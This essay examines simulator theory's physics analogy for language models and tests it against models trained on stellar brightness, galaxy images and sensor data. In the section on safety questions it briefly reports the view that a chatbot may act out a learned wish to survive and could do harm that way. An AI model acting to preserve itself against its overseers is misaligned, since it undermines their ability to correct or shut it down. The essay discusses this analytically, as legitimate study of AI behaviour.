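# The physics analogy in simulator theory and models that predict physical measurements

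## What simulator theory says and why physical data tests it

Simulator theory is an account of what kind of thing a large language model is. The pseudonymous writer janus set it out in "Simulators", an essay published on the online forum LessWrong on 2 September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The essay's central comparison is with physics. The laws of physics are fixed and general, and they are distinct from the temporary things they govern, such as people, storms and stones. janus proposes that a language model relates to the characters in its output roughly as the laws of physics relate to a person. On this view, the model is a rule for how text continues, and the characters are patterns that appear when the rule is applied.

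Nearly all of janus's examples are of text. Researchers have since trained very similar models on the brightness of stars, images of galaxies, and the output of electrical and optical sensors. This data comes from physical processes and has no human author. Simulator theory takes its main analogy from physics, so it ought to describe these models well. How well it does should show which of its claims are about prediction in general and which are about human writing.

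### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. After "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris" and a little to each of the other tokens.

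At each position in an existing text, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows. It computes a penalty called log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. In bits, the penalty is 1 for a probability of 1/2, 2 for 1/4, and 10 for 1/1024, so confident mistakes bring large penalties. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over a very large body of text. This is called self-supervised learning, because the next token in the text serves as the right answer and nobody has to label anything.

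The theory relies on log loss being a proper scoring rule, which means that no prediction has a lower average loss than the true frequencies. Suppose a phrase continues with one word 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent of the time. A model that predicts exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.88 bits, while one that exaggerates them to 90 and 10 per cent averages 1.10 bits. janus's strict version of the theory applies only to models trained under a proper scoring rule, since only such a rule directly rewards matching the probabilities in the data.

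The trained model outputs only probabilities for the next token. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back into the model. Repeating these steps produces a rollout. During training, the model's context at every position is real text, never its own earlier output.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "base model" for a language model that has gone through only this stage of training. A base model continues whatever text it receives. It may follow a question with an answer, or with four more questions if the text looks like an exam paper. Shanahan and colleagues describe how developers turn a base model into a simple conversation partner. They add software that alternates the user's text with the model's,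 and they place a short script at the start that describes a helpful AI and gives some sample dialogue. Commercial developers also train the model further on conversations, rewarding responses they like and discouraging those they do not. This post-training produces an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude.

Simulator theory is primarily a theory of base models, and how far it holds for assistants remains open. Shanahan and colleagues warned in 2023 that the distinction between the model and its characters might start to break down under reinforcement learning. Almost three years later, Marks and colleagues still consider it unresolved whether anything besides the simulated character drives an assistant's behavior. A model of starlight isn't trained to be an assistant, so it avoids this complication.

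### Simulators and simulacra

Writers on AI safety speculated about powerful AI long before there was any to examine. Scott Alexander, explaining janus's essay to lay readers on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists three kinds they imagined. An agent pursues a built-in goal such as stopping global warming, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next one, and an oracle answers questions. janus rejected all three as descriptions of a base model, along with the tool, which someone builds for one specific task, and behaviour cloning, in which a program copies a skill from records of a person exercising it. A base model can generate text that fits any of the five, but its training doesn't aim at any of them in particular, and its training text comes from too many different people to count as a record of one person's skill.

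Alexander repeats an anecdote from the essay to show why a language model isn't an oracle. A user asked a model a question and got a foolish answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a good one. An oracle would have given its best answer the first time, but a system that continues text can answer differently when it is given a different text to continue.

Instead of the five categories, janus proposed the simulator, a model trained to predict its data and viewed as the rule that governs how new sequences unfold. Whatever appears in those sequences is a simulacrum (plural simulacra). Marks and colleagues print a story that shows the difference. They gave the base model underlying Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning and let it write the rest. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job at Nexus Corp, unaware that he has been pursuing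 the same job for months. David weighs friendship against ambition and gives her a lukewarm reference. Linda, David and their rivalry are simulacra, and the network that generated the sentences is the simulator. It makes sense to ask what David wants, and a reader needs to know the answer to understand the story. The same question about the network has no such obvious answer, because the same network with the same parameters would continue a story about a generous David, or a page of chess moves, if given a different opening.

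On this view, the assistant is one more simulacrum. Alexander describes ChatGPT as a model that post-training has confined to playing one character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant.

Simulacra can also be much less definite than characters in a novel. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with a game of 20 questions in which a dialogue agent (a language model set up for conversation) chooses the secret object and a human guesses. Unlike a human player, the agent doesn't settle on an object at the start, and each of its replies only has to be consistent with the earlier ones. If the human gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the agent's reply, the agent may name a different object that fits all the same answers. Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as holding a range of possible simulacra that narrows as the text grows.

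In simulator theory, "simulation" refers to the sequence of tokens as it unfolds, one draw at a time. The network need not contain a small working copy of Linda or her office. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether simulacra are represented inside the model. They also use "simulator" slightly more broadly than janus does, to mean the model together with the sampling loop and the user interface. The difference matters little because the loop only draws tokens and appends them, but the narrower use is more convenient for discussing what training has put into the model.

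LessWrong's index of posts on *simulator theory* lists 168 comments on the essay and several follow-up essays from the first half of 2023. Shanahan and colleagues brought its vocabulary into academic writing that May, and Marks and colleagues credit janus among the earlier sources of their own model. The theory has no settled later version. The organisers of a discussion series, the *Simulator seminar sequence*, called it "actively under development", which is a good reason to judge it by its 2022 definitions.

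### Models of physical measurements

Those definitions do not require language. janus counts any model trained by prediction on self-supervised data as a simulator, whatever its architecture or data type, and names pixels and game states as examples alongside natural language and code. The essay also mentions the weather as something a good predictor could predict. Sensor readings are not on the list, but the list is open-ended, and telescope cameras produce pixels. Since janus's own definition extends to physical data, defenders of the theory could not dismiss a failure there by saying that someone else had stretched it.

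Some models already predict telescope pixels. Duraphe, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *What AstroPT knows about galaxies*, study a model "deliberately built to resemble" a large language model. It splits an image of a galaxy into patches, puts them in order and treats them like tokens. The Euclid Collaboration (2025), in *Exploring galaxy properties with a multi-modal foundation model*, describes a version that predicts the next square of 16 by 16 pixels. Duraphe and colleagues acknowledge that the resemblance is limited, since galaxies are not language and image patches do not come from a fixed vocabulary as tokens do.

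A measurement predictor is a model trained to predict what an instrument recorded while it responded to a physical process. In *The Scaling Law in Stellar Light Curves*, Pan, Ting and colleagues (2024) built one using the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019. They started from random parameters, so their models had never been trained on text. The data came from NASA's Kepler space telescope, which measured the brightness of stars about every 29.4 minutes between 2009 and 2013. Each reading was one token, and 17,201 stars provided 0.7 billion tokens. They cut these into stretches of 80 readings, a little over a day and a half each, and trained the models to predict each reading from those before it. The largest model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, captured both the slow oscillations of stars with weak surface gravity and the quick oscillations of stars with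 strong surface gravity. In *A Phenomenological AI Foundation Model for Physical Signals*, Lien and colleagues (2024) at the company Archetype AI describe a model for ordinary sensors. They trained this single model on 0.59 billion samples, including measurements of electrical current and fluid flow and readings from optical sensors. The description of what it can do comes from the company itself.

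Many models that predict numbers fall outside this class. Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3 learned from more than a trillion data points. According to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), these include counts of visits to Wikipedia pages and of Google searches. The counts record what people chose to read and look up, even though nobody composed them to express anything, so a model trained on them is a poor test of what happens when people are absent from the data.

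A model that predicts measurements may not meet janus's strict definition. In the star models, brightness is continuous, and Pan and colleagues replaced log loss with Huber loss, a variant of squared error that gives less weight to extreme values. A model trained this way outputs one expected value for the next reading and no probabilities for the alternatives. Other designs are closer to how language models are trained. *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes the forecasting model Chronos as sorting numerical readings into a discrete vocabulary and training on them with cross-entropy, another name for log loss.

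### The two questions

With physical data, researchers can change where the data came from and keep much else the same. Pan and colleagues reused the GPT-2 design with minor modifications, and their models, like a language model, predict a sequence one step at a time. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, since the star data amount to 0.7 billion tokens, while current language models typically learn from trillions, and the scoring rule also differs. Still, it comes closer to one than any comparison using text alone could, because every large body of text has authors.

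The first question is whether the physics analogy fits models that predict measurements better than it fits language models. It fits better if more of its parts apply: a fixed law behind the data, a state on which the law acts, and a learned rule that approximates the law. A better fit seems likely but isn't certain. A star's brightness varies because of processes inside the star, whereas the next word on a page depends on physics only through a writer, whose memories and purposes are mostly missing from the page. However, one brightness measurement every half hour may reveal as little about a star's interior as a paragraph reveals about its author, and a model can predict the measurements well without having learned the law that produced them.

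The other question, which concerns safety, is which of the theory's claims still hold when no person wrote the data. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander considers the conclusion that a pure simulator is no cause for worry and that danger begins when training makes it simulate an agent. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator has no agency, beliefs or goals of its own. They attribute a chatbot's talk of wanting to survive to its training text, which is full of human characters who want to survive, but add that a chatbot acting out such a wish could do as much harm as a person who really had it.

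These claims rest on different arguments. If a model has no goals because it learned only to predict the next element, the same should be true of a model of starlight, at least when its scoring rule is of the right kind. Arguments based on the characters people write about don't apply to such a model, because a record of stellar brightness contains no characters. Any reassurance those arguments offer is therefore only as good as the human writing in the training data.

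A model that takes in 80 brightness readings and returns a number is harmless for reasons unrelated to simulators, so its harmlessness is not enough to support simulator theory's safety claim. The argument for that claim must also hold for physical data.

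## The physics analogy, part by part

janus's comparison between a language model and the laws of physics has four parts. The trained model corresponds to the law, the prompt to the initial condition, one added token to one step of time, and a simulacrum to a thing in the world.

### What corresponds to what

janus also compares language models to Conway's Game of Life, which shows the four parts on a small scale. The game takes place on a grid of square cells, each either live or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live at the next step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and all other cells are dead. This rule is the entire law. The player chooses which cells are live at the start and then only watches. One arrangement of five live cells, known as a glider, reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal, so that it seems to travel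 across the grid. The rule itself contains no mention of gliders.

| Part of the analogy | Physics | Game of Life | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The laws of nature | The rule about live neighbours | The trained model, viewed as a transition rule |
| Initial condition | The arrangement of matter at the start | The cells that are live at the start | The prompt |
| Time step | A moment of physical time | One update of the grid | One added token |
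| Thing in the world | A person or a stone | A glider | A simulacrum, such as a character |

In each column, the law doesn't favor any of the things it governs. The same physics applies to people with opposite aims and to rocks, which have none. janus used this point against the idea that a language model is an actor whose only desire is to play its roles well. By the same reasoning, one could describe physics as an agent whose only desire is to move the universe along according to its laws, but adding this agent explains nothing new.

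The time step is the loosest of the four matches. A step in physics covers a definite amount of time, but a token doesn't. A story can skip ten years in three words or spend a page on one second. Tokens are ordered like moments, since each one depends on those before it.

### The rule in symbols

The 2022 essay only sketched the analogy, and janus promised that the next post would be all about it, but that post seems never to have appeared. In a later review of the essay, janus reported writing little more on the subject for LessWrong and listed a more precise account of the analogy and its limits among the work still worth doing.

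The nearest substitute came from the seminar on simulator theory. *Semiotic physics*, an early draft of one of its write-ups, starts from three things nobody could do with models like GPT: explain why a model wrote a particular completion, find the properties of a text that predict how it will continue, and control those properties. Semiotics is the study of signs, and semiotic physics is the search for laws that describe how signs follow one another in a model's output. Jan Kirchner and colleagues published the finished version in January 2023 and corrected it the next month. Another writer explained the idea informally in a companion note.

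The definitions use an alphabet T, the set of all tokens, and T*, the set of all finite sequences of tokens. ΔT is the set of all probability distributions over T.

- The transition rule, θ: T* → ΔT, takes the sequence so far and returns a probability for every possible next token.
- The sampling procedure, φ: T* → T, takes the sequence so far and returns one token, chosen from those to which θ gives a probability above zero.
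- The evolution operator, ψ(s) = sφ(s), adds that token to the end of the sequence s. Applying ψ repeatedly produces a rollout.

In a simple example, the alphabet has two tokens, 0 and 1, and the transition rule gives 1 a probability of 0.8 whatever came before. Given the sequence 01, θ returns 0.2 for 0 and 0.8 for 1. If φ then draws 1, ψ returns 011. The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the continuation 1, 1, 0 has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128.

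φ and ψ aren't functions in the ordinary sense, since the same sequence can lead to different results on different runs. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, a formal study of a language model that simulates a coin toss, deals with this by moving the chance outside. A deterministic function takes the probabilities and a random number between 0 and 1, and returns the token. In the example above, a random number below 0.2 could give 0 and any other number 1. The random number then does the work of the unknown details of a real toss, such as the position of the hand. janus has suggested a parallel in quantum mechanics, where an equation describes how a system changes over time but a measurement yields only one of several possible results. On this comparison, drawing a token corresponds to the measurement.

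However, neither version of physics has anything like the choice of sampling procedure that people make when they run a language model. In one of Simmons's examples, a model responds to "flip a coin" with a probability of 0.51 for "Heads" and 0.49 for "Tails", which is close to a fair coin. A sampler that always picks the most likely token would produce "Heads" every time.

Kirchner and colleagues also tested their definitions on coin flips. They had ada, one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, generate strings of 0 for tails and 1 for heads, with all other tokens blocked. A fair coin ends a sequence on heads as often as on tails, but the model's sequences ended on tails much more often. After producing the same token four or five times in a row, the model tended to keep repeating it, with a probability close to 1 at each step.

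Such repetition provides counterexamples to the first theorem of semiotic physics, Proposition 1, as originally stated. The proposition claimed that the probability of a "token bridge", a particular sequence that leads from one given token to another, falls steadily and approaches zero as the bridge gets longer. Readers soon found counterexamples. If a model always follows a zero with another zero, a row of zeros has a probability of 1 at any length. Even when every step has a probability below 1, the product need not approach zero. Suppose that after n zeros the chance of another is 1 − 1/(n + 1)². Starting from a single zero, the chance that the row never ends is then exactly 1/2. A longer bridge can also be more probable than a shorter one with the same ends. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 is probably more likely than 1, 2, 3, 5.

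The February correction added the condition that, for some ε above zero, the model gives practically no token, in any context, a probability greater than 1 − ε. A sequence of B steps then has a probability of at most about (1 − ε)^B, which does approach zero as B grows. The revised claim also covers only sequences that grow by adding tokens at the end. In theory, ordinary language models meet the condition, because the last operation in the network never outputs a probability of exactly 1 and the number of possible contexts is finite. Kirchner and colleagues accept that a model caught in a strong loop may still violate the condition. A computer with limited precision can round a probability of 0.99999999 up to 1.

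They borrow more from physics in their second proposition. In mechanics, a quantity called the "action" is calculated for each whole path a system could take, and its values determine which path the system follows. Kirchner and colleagues define an average action for token sequences and claim that, over long distances, the single most likely route determines how fast the total probability of getting from one token to another shrinks. A fair coin is a counterexample even to the corrected version. Each route of B flips has a probability of 1/2^B, but there are so many routes that the chance of ending on heads stays at 1/2. Only the repaired first proposition holds, and it applies to any random process that meets its condition, including dice rolls.

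The definitions are just as easy to satisfy. Even an untrained network with random parameters has a transition rule. A critic on LessWrong objected that almost any system that feeds its results back into itself would count as a simulator in this sense, citing AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess. A defender of the theory replied that the difference is in the training. Given the first 20 moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, AlphaZero won't continue in Carlsen's style, because it was trained to win, not to continue games faithfully. The reply is sound, but it means that the formalism alone can't justify the analogy. The transition rule also has to be connected to the process behind the data, and in simulator theory the training objective provides that connection.

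### Why lower loss brings the model closer to the law

janus claims that guessing the right theory of physics is equivalent to minimising predictive loss. A short calculation supports the claim. Let p(x) be the true probability of outcome x in some situation and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The model's expected log loss, in bits, is

−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)].

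The first term on the right is the entropy of the data. It measures how unpredictable the outcomes are even to someone who knows the true probabilities, and it does not depend on the model. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the truth. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q and p are identical. This follows because ln z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Setting z = q(x)/p(x) and averaging over the true probabilities gives Σ p(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)] ≤ Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) ≤ 0, where the sums run over the outcomes that can occur. Reversing the sign gives the result.

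The expected loss is the entropy of the data, the minimum any model can achieve, plus a penalty for predicting the wrong probabilities. For example, a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time has an entropy of 0.722 bits per toss. A model that gives heads a probability of 50 per cent has an expected loss of 1 bit per toss, so its penalty is 0.278 bits.

| Predicted chance of heads | Expected loss (bits) | Entropy of the coin | Divergence |
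|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| 0.7 | 0.759 | 0.722 | 0.037 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.786 | 0.722 | 0.064 |
| 0.99 | 1.340 | 0.722 | 0.618 |

The same split applies after every possible context, and training averages the results, weighting each context by its frequency in the data. The losses along a sequence add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the whole sequence. So the model with the lowest total loss is the one that gave the observed data the highest probability. Scientists also use this standard to compare theories.

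With unlimited data, one could find the transition rule by counting what follows each context. janus describes the laws of physics as containing the same information as such a table of counts, in a far more compressed form. Text has too many possible contexts for anyone to build the table. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of 1,024 tokens, which by Kirchner's estimate allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ different sequences. A model can do well only by finding regularities that apply to contexts that were not in its training data. If it finds the wrong regularities, it can still generate rollouts, but they will drift away from what actually happens.

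### Where the data falls short of the law

The calculation shows that a perfect model has the true probabilities for the next element, given what the data records. Having those probabilities isn't necessarily the same as having the law that produced the data, and janus raised two difficulties in the essay.

Training data may omit conditions that affected the outcome. For example, a machine picks one of two coins at random, tosses it many times and records only the results. One coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The best prediction for the first toss is 50 per cent heads, which matches neither coin. If the first toss lands heads, the machine has probably picked the first coin, and the best prediction for the second toss rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. The best prediction changes with every toss, even though the coins stay the same, because each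 result is evidence about which coin is in use. If the record named the coin, the expected loss would be 0.469 bits on every toss. Without the name, the expected loss on the first toss is 1 bit.

A perfect predictor of this record combines the physics of coins with an inference about what the record leaves out. janus accepts that language models are in the same position, since the opening of a document leaves most of what led to the next word undetermined. In a comparison of simulator-like systems, janus lists the use of input as partial evidence among GPT's properties. For physics, janus attributes any unpredictability that remains after all possible observation and thought to chance in the laws themselves or to hidden variables that nobody could ever know. Much of the unpredictability in text comes instead from things that someone knows but the text hasn't yet revealed, such as how a novelist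 will end a chapter.

The other difficulty is that the data may cover only some of the possible conditions, and several laws may fit it equally well. Measurements of stones dropped from a table agree about as well with a law that ignores air resistance as with one that includes it, but the two laws give very different speeds for a stone dropped from an aircraft. Since training weights each context by its frequency, a context that never occurs in the training data adds nothing to the loss, whatever the model would predict there. The law a network learns, among those that fit, then depends on its design and training procedure. Low training loss alone doesn't guarantee that the model's rule agrees with the true one on unusual prompts.

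### The student who fails the test

In the parable in janus's essay, a student answers an exam question wrongly. We attribute the mistake to the student's lack of knowledge, not to the laws of physics, even though those laws governed every movement of the student's pen. Anyone who did attribute it to the laws could be shown another student who answered correctly under the same laws.

janus applies this directly to language models. A wrong answer shows what one simulacrum did after one prompt, and another prompt may produce a better-informed simulacrum from the same parameters. The essay cites several results with GPT-3. Changing the order of the examples in a prompt raised accuracy on a benchmark by up to 30 per cent, capitalising the correct answers raised accuracy by 30 per cent, and a prompt in the form of Python code raised accuracy at sorting lists by 400 per cent. People who had tested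 the model with one prompt and announced what it couldn't do had made the mistake in the parable.

But janus also warned against taking the parable too far, because laws and configurations play different roles in a language model than they do in nature. When a model names Paris as the capital of France, the answer comes from its parameters, which are part of the rule, and not from the question. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence about what the model has learned, while failure under every prompt anyone can think of is strong evidence that the knowledge is missing. We couldn't draw a similar conclusion about the laws of physics from a whole class of failing students. A commenter on the essay suggested thinking of a model as something like a compression algorithm, which holds a fact well if a simple prompt can bring it out.

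### A large rule and a small state

In physics, a simple rule can govern how a very large state changes. The Schrödinger equation, the basic law of change in quantum mechanics, fits on one line and applies to systems with any number of particles. The companion note on semiotic physics points out that a language model is the reverse, with a very large rule acting on a small state.

Kirchner put the number of possible states of the universe at any moment between 10 to the power of 10⁷⁷ and 10 to the power of 10⁸¹, far more than the 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible sequences in a full GPT-2 context. Each of those sequences takes up about 16,000 bits, or two kilobytes. The parameters of the largest GPT-2 model, about 1.5 billion numbers of four bytes each, take up six gigabytes, three million times as much. The gap in size between parameters and context can be just as large in models of measurements, as it is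 in the largest star model of Pan and colleagues.

Language models need large rules partly because text consists of signs. Gravity acts on the Eiffel Tower's mass without any stored information about the tower. A model continuing a sentence about the Eiffel Tower receives only the name, so its parameters have to store information about the tower's height, city and tourists. Kirchner and colleagues compare this to an interpreter that translates short codes into their meanings. They see no equivalent in physical law, which acts on the things themselves.

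A rule of this kind is also less permanent than a law of nature. It stays fixed while people use the language model, but further training changes the parameters and therefore the rule. The rule is unlikely to fit in one line, because, as the companion note's author remarks, that would require a surprising degree of order in billions of parameters.

### Whether a token is a state

Kirchner and colleagues call each token a state and the sequence of tokens a trajectory. Others objected to this usage before Kirchner and colleagues published it. In physics, a system's state normally includes everything about its present that affects its future. A single token doesn't meet that definition, since the probabilities for the next token depend on the whole context. A commenter proposed calling the entire sequence the state.

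Kirchner replied that treating the token as the state keeps the mathematics cleaner and matches his geometric picture, in which the state is the system's position and the next step may also depend on the direction it came from. For example, a photograph of a pendulum shows its position but not the direction of its swing, which can be worked out by adding a photograph taken a moment earlier. Kirchner added that he would change his mind if given a convincing argument against his choice. Physicists usually include both position and velocity in a pendulum's state so that the state alone determines what comes next. By that convention, a language model's state is its whole context, and this is the better choice for a comparison with physics.

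Another commenter, a mathematician, doubted that any fixed choice of state would work. The latest token is the current state for a coin tossed repeatedly, but not for someone writing out the digits of pi, where 4 follows the first 1 and 5 follows the second. The writer may also get bored and switch to the digits of another number. A token may also be too small a unit, just as one frame of a film might count as a state but one pixel wouldn't. Texts don't always follow a single situation through time, either. Novels jump between characters and back into the past. One could answer that the model follows the author instead of the story, but the commenter asked how much the simulation would then have to include. If the second half of a book is gloomier because the author lost a job, a simulation of the book would seem to need the author's life as well.

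The critic's main objection was that a text shows only part of the situation it describes. Someone telling a story about a princess may picture her in a blue dress and never mention it, so the words are at most a rendering of the state. With a language model, the dress may have no definite colour, only a range of possible colours that narrows when somebody asks about it, as in a game of 20 questions where the answerer has not chosen an object in advance. The most awkward case is a user who refers to the dress as red after the story has established that it is blue. The physics analogy does not cover this case, because nobody can edit the present so that it contradicts the past. The critic concluded that a language model can act as a simulator but is not one.

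Luke Marks's *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) addresses part of this objection with a later formal model. It keeps Kirchner's idea of the simulator as a dynamical system but separates the state from the text. The state is a set of worlds, and the simulation starts from an empty state of maximum uncertainty. At each step, the simulator adds worlds to the set, then draws the next token from a distribution that depends on the history of these states. The princess's dress can have a colour in such a world even if the text never mentions the dress. Marks makes the extra assumption that simulators internally represent possible configurations of real systems, whereas Kirchner's definitions apply however a network computes its probabilities.

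The simulacrum's place in the analogy is also disputed. *Semiotic physics* identifies it with a particular trajectory, which is a piece of text. Commenters preferred to treat simulacra as the things a text is about. A character can leave the scene while the text continues, and the same character can appear in many texts. On that view, "simulacrum" is as flexible a word as "thing", which can refer to a person, two people or a person's hand. Simmons adds an observer who interprets the text, though physical events such as a stone falling need no interpreter. The tokens "Heads" and "Tails" count as the two sides of a coin because a reader interprets them that way, and the simulation succeeds if the interpreted results have the same probabilities as the reader's own model of the coin.

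### Token physics and real physics

Some readers of janus's essay took the analogy further. They reasoned that if training lowered the loss far enough, a model might predict text by simulating the whole physical world, including the people who write, and that its token physics would then be a simulation of real physics.

Kirchner and colleagues were undecided about whether a language model would learn something like the Schrödinger equation. Physical brains wrote all text, even fantasy novels, so something close to this equation presumably generated it, and a model that reproduced the equation should have the lowest possible loss. But the equation needs a quantum state as its input, and a model receives only words. The model would have to consider every physical state that could have led to those words, calculate how each would develop, and combine the results in proportion to their probabilities.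 This would take a prohibitive amount of computation, and Kirchner and colleagues expected models to rely on shortcuts for at least the next two to ten years.

The companion note argues that token physics would not become real physics even if a model could do all this. Its argument starts with a large collection of texts, written either by people or by a perfect model that simulates people down to their thought processes. The Schrödinger equation would explain the texts in either case, but not usefully. Readers explain human writing by what the writers meant and wanted. The same explanation would work for the model's texts, because the model would be reproducing human thought. Token physics would then have converged on human meaning, but its particles would still be tokens instead of quarks, and its larger objects would be stories instead of stars.

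Part of this argument is true by definition. A transition rule for text takes tokens and returns probabilities for tokens, so it can't be an equation about quarks, whatever the network does internally. The more interesting claim is that the useful laws of text concern meaning, and the laws Kirchner and colleagues propose fit it well. Several come from the philosopher Paul Grice, who described the maxims speakers follow in cooperative conversation. For example, if a prompt mentions two bottles of wine on a table, the continuation is unlikely to reveal a third, even though "there are two bottles" is strictly true when there are three. Another proposed law is Chekhov's gun, the principle that a gun in the first act of a play should go off in a later one. These laws describe habits of human authors and have many exceptions, and Kirchner and colleagues advise against relying on Grice's maxims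 where safety is at stake.

The argument applies differently to instrument readings, because a pendulum's angle appears in its equation of motion and the word "pendulum" does not. For small swings without friction, readings of the angle x₁, x₂, x₃, ... taken at equal intervals Δt obey the formula xₙ₊₁ = 2 cos(ωΔt) xₙ − xₙ₋₁, where ω is a constant that sets the speed of the swing. This formula is the pendulum's law of motion in another form, and it is also a transition rule that puts all the probability on one value. The state consists of two readings, and the rule contains a single constant. A model that learned this rule would fit janus's analogy better than any language model does. Even so, the readings would not be enough to work out everything about the pendulum. Since ω depends only on the ratio of gravity to length, a pendulum twice as long under twice the gravity would produce the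 same readings.

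## How written text and physical measurements differ as records of the world

Few real records are as direct as readings of a pendulum's angle. A telescope, a thermometer or a person records an event, and a model trained on that record has to predict whatever the recorder adds, leaves out or gets wrong.

### How each kind of record arises

In authored data, someone chose each element in order to express something. Written text is the main example. A writer who knows about an event selects the parts worth mentioning, makes claims about them, gets some of them wrong and may invent others. In measurement data, an instrument produced each element by responding to a physical process. Mercader-Perez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What's Real*, put this as a formula:

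Observation = f(Signal, Instrument) + Noise.

The signal is what the object gives off, such as the light of a galaxy. The function f describes how the instrument changes the signal. For example, a telescope's optics spread a point of light into a small blur, and a camera's sensor may not respond in exact proportion to the light that reaches it. Noise is the remaining random variation. The formula leaves out the choice of where and when to point the instrument, which also affects the data.

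Suppose it rains on half the days in a town. A diarist mentions rain on 40 per cent of the wet days, when it spoils her plans, and never on dry days. Rain then appears in 20 per cent of her entries, and a model of the diary gets the lowest average log loss by giving rain a probability of 0.2. A rain gauge that misses one wet day in ten shows rain on 45 per cent of days. Both records understate the rain, for different reasons. The gauge's errors depend on things like wind. The diarist's omissions depend on her plans and what she thought worth writing down, so a model has to learn something about these to predict the diary well.

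Measurements, like text, involve theory and judgement, so the use of inference doesn't distinguish the two. In *Reanalyses and Observations*, an essay on measurement in weather science, Parker (2016) points out that meteorologists often correct a rain gauge's raw reading with an equation for how much rain the wind carries past it, and that they sometimes calculate relative humidity from two thermometer readings and a pressure reading.

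A diarist chooses her words for a reader, even if that reader is only herself. This distinguishes her from a thermometer, although one could treat her as an instrument too, since her sentences reflect the state of her brain much as a thermometer's reading reflects its temperature. A practical test is to ask whether the record would have been different if someone had wanted to convey something else. The diary would have been, but the rain gauge's reading would not, unless an official changed the number to make the town look sunny, in which case the number would be authored.

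### Three roles for people

People can be involved in data as authors, as objects or as designers. An author chooses an element of the data to express something. An object is what the element records. A designer decides how the recording works: which instrument to use, where to point it, how often to take a reading and which readings to keep.

A heart monitor's recording has a patient as its object, and engineers and nurses as its designers, but it has no author. A doctor's note about the same patient does have an author. A diarist is both the author and the main object of her diary. The Wikipedia pageview counts in TimesFM-3's training data have millions of people as objects and no author.

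The phrase "data without people" is ambiguous because it can mean data that no person wrote or data that does not describe people. In either case, someone designed the dataset.

### A star's brightness

A star's brightness readings are about as close to pure measurement data as anything in use, because no person wrote them or appears in them. But they still reflect a design decision about how often to take them. Pan and colleagues used Kepler readings taken every half hour, which can't follow an oscillation that repeats more often than about once an hour. A star like the Sun oscillates roughly every five minutes, so a model trained on these readings would learn nothing useful about that motion.

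Zhao and Ting (2026), in *Foundation Models for Astrophysics*, list other decisions that still affect survey data: which objects astronomers targeted, how faint an object the survey could detect, how often it observed each one and which readings the team discarded. Researchers usually test a model on a random part of the survey that supplied its training data. The training and test data then reflect the same decisions, so a model can score well by relying on their effects. Zhao and Ting recommend testing on an instrument, region of sky or type of object that was withheld entirely from training.

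Models trained on astronomical data learn about the instrument as well as the sky. Mercader-Perez and colleagues used AION-1, an existing model trained on data from several surveys, to find the most unusual of about 100,000 galaxies. The top twelve included images with pixels saturated by bright stars, images with rainbow-coloured bands and images full of noise. Images like these can be rare even if the galaxies in them are common. They report that the Euclid Collaboration's model had the same problem.

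One method uses images of the same galaxies from two surveys, the DESI Legacy Imaging Surveys and the Hyper Suprime-Cam survey. The model has to generate one survey's image of a galaxy without seeing it. One part of the network, the physics encoder, receives the other survey's image of the same galaxy. Another part, the instrument encoder, receives up to five images of different galaxies from the survey whose image the model must generate. The physics encoder can help only by passing on what both telescopes saw in the galaxy. Because the instrument encoder never receives an image of that galaxy, it can help only by passing on what the same telescope's images of different galaxies have in common.

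With the physics encoder, the twelve most unusual images showed merging and disturbed galaxies, with none of the faults that AION-1 had picked out. In another test, a network was trained to estimate galaxy shapes from real Hyper Suprime-Cam images. It accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in shape on real images and 81 per cent on images that the model had generated from the other survey.

The separation between the physics and instrument encoders is incomplete. A galaxy's apparent size and brightness depend on its distance as well as on the telescope's blur and sensitivity, so the instrument encoder retains some information about the galaxies. Observing conditions vary across the sky, so the physics encoder retains some information about them. The method also needs two instruments that observed the same objects. A model trained on one telescope's data lacks this comparison, and its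 prediction loss does not reward it for separating a galaxy's properties from the telescope's effects.

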